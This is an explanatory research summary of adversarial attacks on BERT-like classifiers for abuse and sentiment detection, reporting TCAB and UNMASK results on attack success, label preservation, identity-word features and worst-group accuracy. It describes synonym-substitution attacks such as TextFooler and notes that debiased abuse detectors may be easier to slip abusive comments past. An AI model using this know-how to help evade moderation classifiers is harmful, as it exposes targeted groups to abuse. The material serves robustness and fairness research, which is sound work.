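In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) measured how easily 12 attacks could fool BERT and two similar models at detecting abusive comments and classifying sentiment. They attacked only texts the model had classified correctly and, in the abuse datasets, only abusive comments. They also asked people to judge whether a sample of the edited texts still fit their original labels.

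The table shows results for TextFooler, the synonym attack, except for the share of labels kept, which is an average over all 12 attacks. The last column multiplies the two figures to estimate roughly how often an attack succeeded without changing the correct label.

| Dataset | Attack success (%) | Labels kept (%) | Estimated true success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SST-2 (film reviews)** | 94 | 50.7 | 48 |
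| **IMDB (film reviews)** | 51 | 52.4 | 27 |
| **Civil Comments (news sites)** | 98 | 81.3 | 80 |
| **Hatebase (abusive comments)** | 83 | 80.7 | 67 |
| **Wikipedia discussion pages** | 82 | 81.2 | 67 |

About half of the successful edits to film reviews may not have been adversarial examples. One attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", which reverses the opinion. Edited abusive comments were more likely to remain abusive, so the weakness of abuse detectors seems real even after discounting edits that changed the meaning. Asthana and colleagues tested each model on the kind of text it was trained on, so their results don't show a link between the attacks and failures in new domains.

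Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, examined which features these classifiers actually use. Their method has four steps.

1. A language model suggests possible misleading features, such as the presence of a certain group of words, and writes a short program to detect each one.
2. Statistical tests keep the features that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the training data.
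3. A language model edits texts to remove each feature without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, the classifier relies on the feature.
4. The developer retrains the classifier on data in which the feature no longer predicts the label.

On Civil Comments, BERT and RoBERTa relied on all ten features that passed the first two steps. Six involved words for demographic identities, such as religious or ethnic groups. Abusive comments often target these groups, so a classifier can learn to treat mentions of them as evidence of abuse.

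The researchers divided the comments into 16 groups, by label and by which of eight identities they mentioned. BERT classified 92.6 per cent of all comments correctly, but only 59.0 per cent in its worst group. Retraining just the final layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 71.8 per cent and lowered overall accuracy to 91.0 per cent. The same retraining raised RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy from 55.7 to 72.1 per cent.

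RoBERTa has the same general design as BERT but better pretraining, which helped with some misleading features and not others. On MNLI, BERT relied on nine of ten suspected features and RoBERTa on six. On HANS, a test designed to defeat classifiers that rely on word overlap, RoBERTa scored 74.5 per cent and BERT about 52.4. But before retraining, RoBERTa did slightly worse than BERT on its worst group in Civil Comments. The better pretraining apparently did little to weaken the link between identity words and abuse.

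Identity words are probably domain-variant, because a group's name may appear mostly in insults on one website and mostly in friendly conversation on another. But Ravuru and Srivastava tested the abuse detectors only on Civil Comments, so they didn't measure whether the use of these words differs between websites. Their method also can't find features such as topic or style, because no short program can reliably detect them.

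Reducing a classifier's reliance on identity words can make it worse at detecting abuse. One alternative to retraining the final layer is to train the main model alongside a simpler one that learns the misleading features. When this method used features found by UNMASK instead of single words selected by PMI, the classifier was more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities but less accurate on abusive ones. Someone trying to get abusive comments past the classifier might therefore find it easier to fool.

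The sentiment results show why a test of this kind can't replace an attack. Ravuru and Srivastava used the same editing method to test 13 suspected features, mostly sentiment words, in BERT classifiers for SST-2 and IMDB. Removing these features without changing the opinion had no significant effect. TextFooler fooled the BERT-like models on SST-2 in 94 per cent of attempts, or about 48 per cent after the rough correction for changed labels. Ravuru and Srivastava measured the average effect of a reasonable edit, whereas an attacker searches for the most damaging one, so a classifier can barely react to most rewordings and still be fooled by a few.

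There is good evidence that BERT-like abuse classifiers rely on identity words and that attacks on them often succeed, but no evidence that this reliance causes the attacks to succeed. Researchers could test this by running the same attack on a classifier before and after removing its reliance on identity words, using both Civil Comments and comments from another website. No known study from 2025 or 2026 has done this, or has measured both weaknesses in a large language model used to detect hate speech.
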